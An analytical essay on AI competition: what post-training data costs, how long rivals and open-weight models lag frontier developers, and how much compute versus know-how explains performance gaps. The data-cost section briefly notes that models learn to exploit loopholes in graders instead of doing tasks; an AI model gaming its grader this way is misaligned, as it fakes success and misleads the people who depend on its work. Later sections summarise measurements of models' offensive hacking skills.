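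The forum participant did consider o1, and suggested that Llama 4 might learn to reason at length simply because it was bigger, which would make OpenAI's special training unnecessary. Llama 4 did not do so when it was released. Llama 3.1 therefore shows that the leaders had little secret advantage in pretraining in mid-2024, but it is poor evidence about post-training since then.

### What developers pay for data

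Post-training has also made data a separate expense. Developers could collect most of their pretraining text from the public web, but for reinforcement learning they have to make or buy tasks. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at developers and their suppliers, explain that a task consists of an instruction and a grader that scores the model's attempt. The model works in an environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program in which it can click and type. Developers also hire specialists to write examples and grade answers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) lists hourly rates for this work from job advertisements. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) gives prices in China for records of what people do in an app.

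| Item | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task for reinforcement learning | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| A copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| An hour of a lawyer's work | $400 | PYMNTS |
| One record of a user's behaviour (China) | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan | Huxiu |

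Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, estimated that each leading US developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on specially prepared data. That is still far less than they spend on compute. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from the public code site GitHub. Buying that many at the prices above would cost between $5 million and $49 million. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 in compute for each task during training, which would add $59 million. The combined cost would be minor for OpenAI, but for MiniMax it would equal at least 45% of its R&D compute spending over nine months.

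Money may be a smaller obstacle than quality. If a grader has a loophole, the model learns to exploit it instead of doing the task, and closing these loopholes takes many rounds of checking. The model also learns nothing from a task it always or never solves, so buyers often want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One founder told Barber and Denain that maintaining quality while producing more tasks was "the number one bottleneck". Even a rival with plenty of money could need months to build a good collection of tasks.

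Rivals can also buy from the leader's suppliers. Lawfare notes that the six biggest Chinese developers reportedly spend over $500 million a year with American data companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* traces that estimate to two entrepreneurs, who said they heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Mercor, one of the American suppliers, says that post-training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 1,928 of its tasks raised the model's success rate on 480 separate tasks from 16% to 27%. Mercor now plans an office in Asia, partly to win Chinese developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. A leader can pay for exclusive use of a set of tasks, but this costs four to five times as much.

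Buying data can also transfer know-how. A well-made task shows what another developer thought worth training on, and ready-made data may reduce the time Chinese developers spend testing training approaches, according to a Forbes report cited by EconoTimes. Developers seem to worry about this. When Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI, several competitors mostly stopped using Scale so that Meta wouldn't see which data they wanted most, Kourabi and Patel report.

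Data from a company's own users is harder for a rival to get. Google can see how hundreds of millions of people use its documents, spreadsheets and maps, and it has made its products harder for outsiders to scrape. Kourabi and Patel think internal politics has kept Google from making full use of this advantage. The makers of the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf, which lack the resources of a frontier developer, have used data from their users to help post-train competitive models. If a capability depends on such data, a rival with the recipe and the chips could still need years to attract enough users.

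### What imitation costs in other industries

Economists have measured how much a follower usually saves. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. But in about half the cases, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the innovation. In about one case in seven, it cost at least as much, often because the innovator had know-how that its patents didn't reveal.

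If AI followed the average, a rival starting from scratch would need about 17 months to imitate something that took the leader two years. It would then be normal for even a competent, well-funded rival not to have matched the leader after one year. But the average comes from physical products, whose costs included factories and the start of manufacturing and marketing, so the percentages may not apply to AI.

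In principle, imitation should be much cheaper in AI, because a rival with the complete recipe might pay for little beyond the final training run, but followers rarely have it. Z.ai's heavy spending outside its final runs suggests that followers still spend a good deal on finding out what works, although some of that money may have gone to original research or synthetic training data.

### When even the leader doesn't know why it succeeded

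In *Uncertain Imitability* (1982), Steven Lippman and Richard Rumelt dropped the assumption that the leader knows its own recipe. They wanted to explain why some firms stay more profitable than their competitors when anyone is free to enter the market and copy them. In their model, a firm's efficiency is random, and the firm learns it only after paying to enter. Nobody, including the firms themselves, can say exactly why the best firms did well. New firms stop entering once the average entrant can't expect to recover its costs, and the lucky firms already in the market go on earning high profits.

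Suppose an attempt at some AI capability costs $1 billion, has a one in five chance of working, and is worth $4 billion if it works. The average attempt then brings in $800 million, which is less than it costs, so no sensible rival tries. The developer that has already succeeded keeps its lead, even though its rivals could afford an attempt and understand the capability just as well. To outsiders, those rivals seem to lack either the knowledge or the money.

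Large training runs probably have some of this uncertainty. Developers make hundreds of choices and can't afford to test each one separately at full size. The choices also interact. In small models, where experiments are cheap, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the savings from individual improvements and got a predicted total of 21.7 times, but the improvements together saved only 7.9 times. Experience doesn't remove the difficulty either. Kourabi and Patel refer to "pretraining problems" at OpenAI, which had led the field with GPT-4, and say that it has since fixed them.

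This kind of uncertainty makes it difficult to distinguish a capability that is hard to build from one that rivals don't know how to build. If a leader handed over its code, data and settings, a rival with the same chips might repeat the run without anyone understanding why it worked. A rival with different chips or data would have to change something, and because the leader couldn't tell it which changes were safe, it would have to run experiments to find out. Its problem could be described as either a shortage of compute or a lack of knowledge, since more compute would let it run the experiments it needs to learn what to do, and already knowing what to do would reduce the compute it needs.

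Outsiders can get some idea of how well a leader understands its own success by watching whether the leader can repeat it. If the capability reappears in the leader's next few models, including smaller and cheaper ones, the leader probably knows what produces it, and there is a method for rivals to learn. If the capability weakens in the next model, luck may have played a large part, and hiring the people who built the original model may not help a rival much.

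## The view that a lead says little until rivals have had time

Perhaps nothing is stopping the rivals, though both explanations so far assume that something is. Even a competent rival with enough money needs time to notice the new capability, decide to match it, train a model, test it and release it. On this view, most leads come from this ordinary delay, and an observer learns something about the rivals only when a lead lasts longer than usual.

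### How far behind open-weight models are

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the usual lag for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. It then looked for earlier closed models, whose parameters are private, with about the same success rate, and counted the months between the release dates. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, in February.

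AISI also ran longer tests in simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI's overall estimate of the lag is therefore 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models it tested through most of 2025.

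AISI treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and because a model that stalls may have met a step it can't solve or may be bad at following a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so they may be slightly more capable than their scores indicate.

In July, AISI would not predict whether open-weight models could repeat the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By the end of the year, one had reached that level. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the open-weight model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well on three new simulated networks as Anthropic's model from June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so the lag was four months to release and five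 to open weights.

Epoch AI gets similar figures by another method. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, with a separate version for cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 160 for GLM-5.3, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They advise caution because some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

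For general ability the lag is shorter. Epoch AI puts it at an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026. Its estimate in October 2025 was about three months, according to the list of findings in its *Open-weight models*. But points don't convert simply into months. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, more than twice the four-month lag.

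The lag also depends on what the test measures and who has seen the questions. In Epoch AI's test of furniture assembly, where models reason about 60 photographs from three builds, open-weight models are about seven months behind. An analysis of 17 benchmarks on an AI forum found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, so a rival may match the leader's score before it is equally good at unfamiliar work.

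Cloutier and colleagues think leads open and close in cycles. They divided the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and scored each era's models on benchmarks from that time. At the start of an era, one company makes an advance and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did, copy it and close the gap. In each new era, open-weight models took half as long as in the previous one to catch up with the first closed model. Three eras allow only two comparisons, and the researchers chose the models and benchmarks partly by taste, so the halving is a shaky basis for a forecast.

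The cycle also shows that ordinary lag overlaps with the other two explanations. At the start of an era, rivals lack some know-how and may also need more chips. The lag is ordinary because they regularly overcome these obstacles within a few months. A company that starts its training run later even has an advantage, because it can use research that others have published in the meantime. A participant in a 2024 forum discussion pointed this out and thought it helped explain why later models of about GPT-4's size were slightly better than GPT-4.

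### Why the lag between two leading companies is different

All these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they are a poor guide to how long OpenAI or Anthropic would need to match the other.

The developers of most leading open-weight models have far less compute than the companies they are chasing, so their lag includes the time they need to make up for that. They can catch up faster by training on a closed model's answers, but they can't begin until that model is available. Two leading companies, by contrast, develop models at the same time. When one announces a capability, the other may have a similar model nearly finished, so its lag could be only a few weeks, which is less time than it would need to train a model in response.

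Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and rivals took different lengths of time to approach its hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good, a lag of only a few weeks. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 had been out since August at the latest, so the lag for open-weight models was about four months.

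The measured lags also compare the best closed model from any company with the best open-weight model from any company. Among the leading companies, the one with the top score changes. In Epoch AI's data, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released on 19 February 2026, scored just above GPT-5.3-Codex, released two weeks earlier. GPT-5.4 Pro, released two weeks after Gemini, scored just above it. Each gap was about one point, but the margin of error on each score is several points, so it is more accurate to call the three models level than to rank them.

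A company can also drop back and recover. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September 2026. About six weeks later, Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, which was 3 points below the two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The September score therefore did not show that Google had lost the ability to build a frontier model. Even the remaining 3-point gap is hard to interpret, because two estimates for GPT-6 Astra differ by the same amount. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it a score of 166. Mantell and Stewart give it 169, presumably because Epoch AI had more test results by then.

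### Capabilities that a company hasn't shown

Outsiders date a capability from the day a company shows it, but the company may have had it for months. Suppose that the leader first has the capability at time L and keeps it private for h_L months, and that the rival first has it at time R and keeps it private for h_R months. Then:

measured lag = (R + h_R) − (L + h_L) = (R − L) + (h_R − h_L)

The first bracket in the result is the true lag, and the second is the difference in how long the two companies waited. Suppose the rival reaches the capability two months after the leader. If the rival then waits five months while the leader waits one, the rival seems to be six months behind. If the waits are swapped, the rival seems to have come first.

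The delay between presenting a model and releasing it can be as long as the lags themselves. OpenAI presented its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. Choosing one date over the other changes o3's apparent lead by almost four months, which is as long as the average lag of open-weight models in 2026.

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published several results so close together that neither company can have been responding to the other. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts that both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, Anthropic first and OpenAI later that day. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that calculating the permanent, a number defined for any square table of numbers, takes a number of additions and multiplications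 that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Both companies also supplied versions that a computer can check.

OpenAI may have hurried to publish when it saw Anthropic's proof, but it had almost certainly done most of the work already. If it had waited another six months, Anthropic would have seemed to have a mathematical ability nobody else could match, and people would have started explaining why OpenAI lacked it.

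The second case came on 5 December. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether they found the same weaknesses. But if only one had announced its finding, the other would have looked behind in a field where it had made a similar discovery.

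A lead in general ability was also matched quickly. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within a week, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) listed the two models as the top of the index. A week is far too short for a new training run, so OpenAI must have been building its model long before it could see Anthropic's score.

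Companies sometimes let outsiders use a model before its release, which gives the public a glimpse of it. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system from PSI proved a 2008 quantum-computing conjecture with the help of an unreleased Anthropic model. A comparison of the models on sale that week would have left out the Anthropic model.

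These cases can't establish how often a rival has an unannounced capability, because two announcements in one day attract attention, while a company with no matching result has nothing to announce. The leader may also keep its best models private, and if it does so for longer than its rivals do, the true lag is longer than the measured one.

### Rivals with other aims

Time helps a rival catch up only if it is trying to. Lee's comparison of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 suggests that their developers may have had different priorities:

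| Epoch AI's index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed a similar pattern on a different test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked it first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, but judged it bad at software engineering.

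OpenAI probably knows how to train a model for software engineering, since it sells a coding product and its models are at or near the top in most other respects. A more likely explanation for its lower scores there is that it gave mathematics more of its chips and staff. But we can't confirm this from the scores, which would look the same if OpenAI had tried just as hard at software engineering and done worse.

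Some skills may not be a priority for anyone. Scores on Epoch AI's furniture test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, though few developers are likely to have set out to improve at assembling furniture. The skill probably improved as models got better at handling images in general. When a company leads in a skill like this, its rivals may not know that they are behind.

### What a year without a match should change

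A simple calculation shows how much an observer should learn from waiting. Its numbers are illustrative, though the six-month lag is within the range that AISI and Epoch AI measured for open-weight models.

Suppose a lead is due to ordinary lag, missing know-how or high cost. Under each explanation, let the probability that nobody has matched the capability after t months be 2^(−t/m), where m is the median time to a match. This assumes that a match is equally likely in every month until one happens. Let m be 6 for ordinary lag and 18 for the other two. Before any time has passed, an observer assigns a probability of 60% to ordinary lag and 20% to each of the others.

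If there is still no match after 12 months, Bayes' rule says to multiply each starting probability by how likely this outcome was under that explanation:

- Ordinary lag: 0.6 × 2^(−12/6) = 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.150
- Missing know-how: 0.2 × 2^(−12/18) = 0.2 × 0.63 = 0.126
- High cost: the same, 0.126

The three results add up to 0.402, and dividing each by this total gives the new probabilities. Repeating the calculation for other periods gives the following, with rounding:

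| Months without a match | Ordinary lag | Missing know-how | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 6 | 49% | 26% | 26% |
| 12 | 37% | 31% | 31% |
| 24 | 19% | 40% | 40% |

The odds of ordinary lag against the other two explanations combined start at 3 to 2 and halve every nine months. After a year, ordinary lag is still the most likely of the three, but its probability has fallen below 50%. After two years, it is the least likely.

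The result depends heavily on the usual lag. For two leading companies, a median of two months might be more realistic than six. The odds of ordinary lag would then fall four times as fast, and three months without a match would reduce its probability to 37%. An observer who judged OpenAI by the lag of open-weight models would therefore wait too long before concluding that its delay was more than ordinary lag.

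The assumption that a match is equally likely in every month is also wrong for a rival that starts only when it sees the leader's release. Such a rival can't finish a new training run in the first three months, whichever explanation is true, so the lack of a match in those months isn't evidence for either one. If the formula applies only from the end of the third month, the probability of ordinary lag after a year is 43% instead of 37%.

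Waiting does not help distinguish missing know-how from high cost as the reason for a lead. The two stay equal in the table because they have the same median duration. One could give them different medians, but there is no good measurement of how long leads last for each reason, so any difference in the results would come from guessing the medians.

### What can separate missing know-how from high cost

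A rival's failed attempt can help distinguish between missing know-how and cost as the obstacle, provided the rival had as much compute as the leader, because cost is then a poor explanation for the failure. If, for example, failure is twice as likely when know-how is missing as when cost is the obstacle, a single failure moves the two explanations from equal odds to 2 to 1 in favour of missing know-how.

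The probability of ordinary lag after a failure depends on how likely a rival only a few months behind is to fail. If failure is as likely under ordinary lag as under high cost, a failure at the end of the first year lowers the probability of ordinary lag from 37% to about 28%, raises that of missing know-how from 31% to about 48%, and lowers that of high cost from 31% to about 24%. This still leaves the question open. Three independent failures would be much more convincing, because they would make the odds 8 to 1 in favor of missing know-how over high cost.

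The condition about compute matters because a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips would probably fail under either explanation, so its failure would hardly affect the odds. Suitable failures are also hard to find, and Meta's trouble with Llama 4 is one of the few public examples of a rich company falling short. Companies have little reason to announce that a training run went badly, so an observer who hears of no failed attempts can't assume that there were none.

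Rivals' successes are easier to see than their failures. If a rival with much less compute than the leader reproduces the capability through its own training, high cost is a poor explanation for why richer rivals haven't.

### When a long wait means less

The calculation assumes that somebody is trying to match the leader. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that nobody is, whichever of the three explanations is true. The probability of no match after t months is then ½ + ½ × 2^(−t/m). After a year without a match, the probability of ordinary lag falls only from 60% to 53%, and after two years it is still 53%. By then, the probability that no rival has been trying is about 84%, so waiting longer reveals very little about what rivals could do. Before counting the months, it helps to look for signs that rivals want the capability, such as a product that needs it or a benchmark they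 report scores on.

Several rivals without a match may provide little more evidence than one, because leading developers read the same papers, hire from the same small group of people and often prepare for the same benchmarks. If three rivals worked independently and each had a median of 18 months, the median time until the first succeeded would be only six months, and a year without a match would be somewhat surprising. But if they all share the same mistaken belief, such as the doubts about very large models before GPT-3, they may behave almost like a single rival. The median for ordinary lag would then be 18 months, the same as for the other two explanations, and a year of waiting would leave the probabilities at 60%, 20% and 20%.

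A very hard test can also make a lead look bigger than it is. In July 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, reported on how well Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 could attack software. The most severe kind of attack lets the attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of 41 attempts, while the most capable models achieved it in 20 on average. Only about three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found level with a leading model from June, though on different tests.

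People also tend to pick a capability to discuss because nobody has matched it. Suppose a company develops 100 new capabilities, and rivals, through ordinary lag, match half of the remaining ones every six months. After one year 25 would still be unmatched, after two years about 6, and after three years one or two. Someone looking for an impressive lead would find one, even though no rival lacked know-how or money. One long lead is therefore weak evidence that a company's rivals are generally incompetent.

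For that one capability, the calculation still works if the starting probabilities describe all new capabilities, including the many that rivals matched quickly. But people usually remember the leads that lasted. Someone who bases the starting probabilities on leads that had already lasted a year would begin at 37%, 31% and 31%. If they then adjusted these figures because the capability had gone unmatched for a year, they would count the same year twice and put ordinary lag at 19%, as if rivals had already had two years.

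## How much of the gap between developers compute explains

Comparing many models can help show whether a rival lacks know-how or compute, which waiting can't do. If only compute mattered, models that used the same amount would get about the same score, whoever built them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tests this on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most are open-weight models from the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The rest include closed models such as GPT-4.5.

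The researchers took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning across academic subjects. They estimated training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data.

### The regression

They fitted this equation to the data:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score y, a fraction between 0 and 1 that the researchers had corrected for lucky guesses. Log-odds suit test scores because moving from 90% to 95% is usually harder than moving from 50% to 55%. The terms on the right are:

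- β₀, a constant that sets the general level.
- β log₁₀(c), the effect of compute. Here c is training compute, and β is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much of it.
- δ, which depends only on the release period. There are three periods of nine months to a year, and δ stands for progress that the whole field shares.
- ν, which depends only on the developer. Ten major developers have their own value, and all the others fall into three groups by the size of their models. The group with the smallest models is the reference point.
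- ε, the part of the score that belongs to the individual model and that nothing else in the equation explains.

The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies a model's odds by e^0.79, or about 2.2. That would raise a score of 50% (odds of 1) to 69%, and a score of 80% to 90%.

Dividing any other effect by β gives the equivalent change in compute, in powers of ten. For the last period, δ is 0.69 and β is 0.79, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5. So a typical developer in the first period needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in the last period to get the same score.

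| Source of the variation in scores | All 809 models | 122 models from major developers |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 32% | 45% |
| Developer and release period | 21% | 19% |
| Individual model | 47% | 36% |

Developers account for most of the middle row, with 14% to 18% of all variation. Compute and developer overlap because the big companies also train the big models, so each share is an average over the orders in which the factors can be added, known as a Shapley value. Suppose compute alone explained 40% of the variation, developers alone explained 25%, and the two together explained 50%. Compute would add 40 points if it came first and 25 if it came second, so its share would be 32.5%.

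Compute thus explains less than half of the variation, even though some models in the data used more than a thousand times as much as others. Developers also differ widely in the scores they get from the same amount of compute. The table gives these differences as compute factors. Microsoft's 60.5, for example, means that a small developer would need 60.5 times as much compute as Microsoft to get the same score. The second column uses only the larger half of the major developers' models. All the values follow from the published coefficients, except Microsoft's and DeepSeek's factors in the first column.

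| Developer | All models (small developers = 1) | Larger models only (Meta = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 10 |
| xAI | 13 | 52 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 31 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 18 |
| Google | 6 | 8 |
| Meta | 5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 7 |

The ranking changes a lot between the columns, so these factors are not a fixed measure of each company's skill. They are also imprecise. In the full sample, the effects for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek are not statistically distinguishable from zero. For OpenAI, the standard error implies a 95% range for the factor from about 0.2 to 550.

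DeepSeek's low factor is probably an artefact of the compute formula. The study lists DeepSeek's V3 model at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is the formula's result when all 671 billion parameters are counted. But V3 uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so its training took about 18 times less compute. With the right figure, DeepSeek would look considerably more efficient.

### What the 80–90% figure measures

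The study's best-known result is that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes this share as "explained by scale alone". The figure does not measure how much of one company's lead over another comes from compute, though it is easy to read it that way.

Mertens and colleagues split the scores of the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, GPT-4.5, into the contributions of each term in their equation. Compute made up 77% of Llama 2's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's. These percentages depend on where the count starts, because a logarithm has no natural zero. The published coefficients reproduce them if the count starts at about 10^18 FLOP. If it starts at 10^21, the shares are about 62% and 84%.

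The change from one model to the other doesn't have this problem. The log-odds rose by 2.5 in total. Compute alone would have raised them by 2.9, more than the whole improvement. Shared progress added 0.7 and the developer 0.3, while the individual-model term fell by 1.3 (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding).

That result depends on GPT-4.5 having used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2. OpenAI hasn't published the figure, so the researchers used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, though they consider those estimates very uncertain. Without that site's estimates, DeepSeek-V3 became the best model of the last period, and compute's contribution fell to +1.5, which was still the largest. But correcting V3's compute would lower that contribution by about another 1.0, to less than the +0.7 from shared progress.

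Even if the original figure is right, it explains why the best model of 2025 beat the best model of 2023. Someone who wants to know why company A is ahead of company B today needs the difference between two models from the same period:

Y_A − Y_B = β log₁₀(c_A / c_B) + (ν_A − ν_B) + (ε_A − ε_B)

Y is the log-odds of the score. If the two companies used the same amount of compute, the first term is zero, and compute explains none of the gap. If A used twice as much, the extra compute would raise its score from 80% to just under 84%. Among the larger models of the major developers, ten times as much compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds, so doubling it would raise A's score to about 82%. The regression is consistent with the view that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute will struggle, but it is little help in judging OpenAI's position relative to Anthropic.

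### How the test affects the answer

Compute might explain less on a different test. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of models to estimate the best score that developers reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They defined the best score as the one that 98% of post-trained models don't exceed, so that a few odd results wouldn't set the limit.

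On MMLU-Pro, base models are close to this limit before any post-training, and the limit at a given level of compute stayed roughly the same over time. On hard competition mathematics, they are far below the limit, which kept rising. For models with 13 billion parameters, the limit rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of that rise probably came from compute, since developers now train models of this size on much more data. Still, a company with better post-training than its rivals would gain little from that advantage on MMLU-Pro.

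Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on the same kind of mathematics problems. Compute still accounted for the largest part of the best models' scores, about 75%, and the gain from shared progress rose from 7.5 times to 11 times. But they had excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering. When they included these models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale. o1 was the clearest example in those years of a company showing something its rivals hadn't, so the main results omit the kind of lead that most needs explaining.

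### What else the developer effect contains

ν is what a developer gets out of its compute beyond what others get. It includes the developer's know-how, but also anything else that its models have in common.

Data probably explains a large part of the gap. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of seven published model recipes and seven public data collections from 2019 to 2025. The newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The largest of these runs used only 10^19 FLOP, and the researchers suspect that careful data selection matters less for big models. If the result holds at all for larger models, a developer could train as skilfully as the leader and still end up well behind because its text was worse. Part of that difference would still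 be know-how, because developers have to work out which text to keep.

The effect can also include compute that the regression doesn't count. Nvidia has the highest developer factor in the study, 61. Its Minitron 4B model reached 15% on MMLU-Pro with a fiftieth of the compute that Google's Flan-UL2 had needed in early 2023. Nvidia made it by removing the least important parts of a model with 15 billion parameters and training what was left to imitate the original (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*). The regression counts only the compute for training the smaller model, but training the original took about 300 times as much. Other developers' models learned from a rival's. Microsoft, for example, trained its small Phi models partly on text that OpenAI's models had written.

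Some of the effect may come from practice for the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. With the same compute, the newer ones scored 7 points higher on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and 19 points higher on school mathematics. The researchers then trained all 56 on the same practice material, which took very little compute, and both differences shrank to about half a point. Some model families had also seemed better than others, and that advantage disappeared too. Knowing how to prepare models for multiple-choice questions is useful, but a rival could copy the method in days.

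The developer effect can also miss know-how, because each developer has a single value of ν for the whole two and a half years. If a company discovers something in the last few months of that period and uses it in one model, most of the benefit ends up in ε, the individual-model term. Yet people suspect this kind of discovery when a company shows a capability that nobody else has.

### Variation within one developer

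The individual-model term varies widely. Among models from the ten major developers, those at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th, after allowing for developer and period. On the mathematics test, the ratio was 186.

If this variation follows a bell curve, two models picked at random from the same developer and period would differ by a factor of four or more about half the time. The same would be true of two equally skilled developers that each released one model. A factor of four corresponds to roughly the difference between 80% and 87% on the test, so a single model's 7-point lead is weak evidence that its developer is better at building models. Comparing several models from each developer gives stronger evidence. With the average of four models from each, the typical gap between equally skilled developers would shrink to a factor of two.

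Much of this variation can be explained without assuming that developers can't repeat their own successes. Companies build some models for programming or to be cheap to run, and may accept lower scores on a general exam in return. The data also compare models from the start of a period with models from nine months later, and ε includes errors in the compute estimates, as the DeepSeek case shows. On the other hand, the data include only released models, so developers may have had worse results that they didn't release.

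The published coefficients imply that OpenAI got only about a quarter as much out of its compute with GPT-4.5 as with a typical OpenAI model, even though it had every reason to use its best methods. Either the compute estimate is about four times too high, or OpenAI couldn't carry its usual efficiency over to its largest model. If the second explanation is right, a rival that hired OpenAI's engineers and bought as many chips might also have gotten disappointing results.

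### Why compute and know-how are hard to separate

The regression adds compute and know-how as separate terms, which assumes that a good method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this assumption is wrong for the switch to Transformers. At 10^16 FLOP, all the improvements they considered together reduce the compute needed by a factor of perhaps 20, far less than the factor of 3,360 they extrapolated for 2023. The larger figure is not robust, since an earlier version of the study, quoted in the forum comment *I don't think it helps support the idea that it's data*, gave 6,930.

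Suppose a leader trains with 10^26 FLOP and has a secret method that multiplies its effective compute by five. A rival has 10^24 FLOP, and at that scale the same method would only double its effective compute. Without the method, the rival is behind the leader by a factor of 500 in effective compute.

| What the rival receives | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 |
| The method | 250 |
| The leader's chips | 5 |
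| Both | 1 |

The method alone halves the gap, and the chips alone reduce it a hundredfold. Together they reduce it by a factor of 500 rather than 200, because the method helps more with the larger number of chips. The extra factor of 2.5 comes from combining them, so any estimate of the percentage of the lead due to compute depends on an arbitrary choice about how to assign that factor.

Mertens and colleagues tested whether newer methods paid off more at scale by letting β differ between periods. It rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, which is consistent with such an effect, but the change was not statistically significant. Nearly all their models were already Transformers, so the data could not show the effect of switching to Transformers, the biggest change that Gundlach and colleagues found.

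Know-how can also determine how much compute a developer can use. Patel and Han argue that research on model design was valuable mainly because it made larger training runs possible. As models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable and memory runs out, and researchers have to solve these problems. A rival with enough chips but no such experience might have to settle for a smaller run. Its weaker model would then seem to an outsider to show the importance of compute.

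Finding better methods can also depend on compute. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a method that works well at scale may look unimpressive in a small test, so a developer with little compute could try it and drop it. But many published ideas took little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The experiments for the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips.

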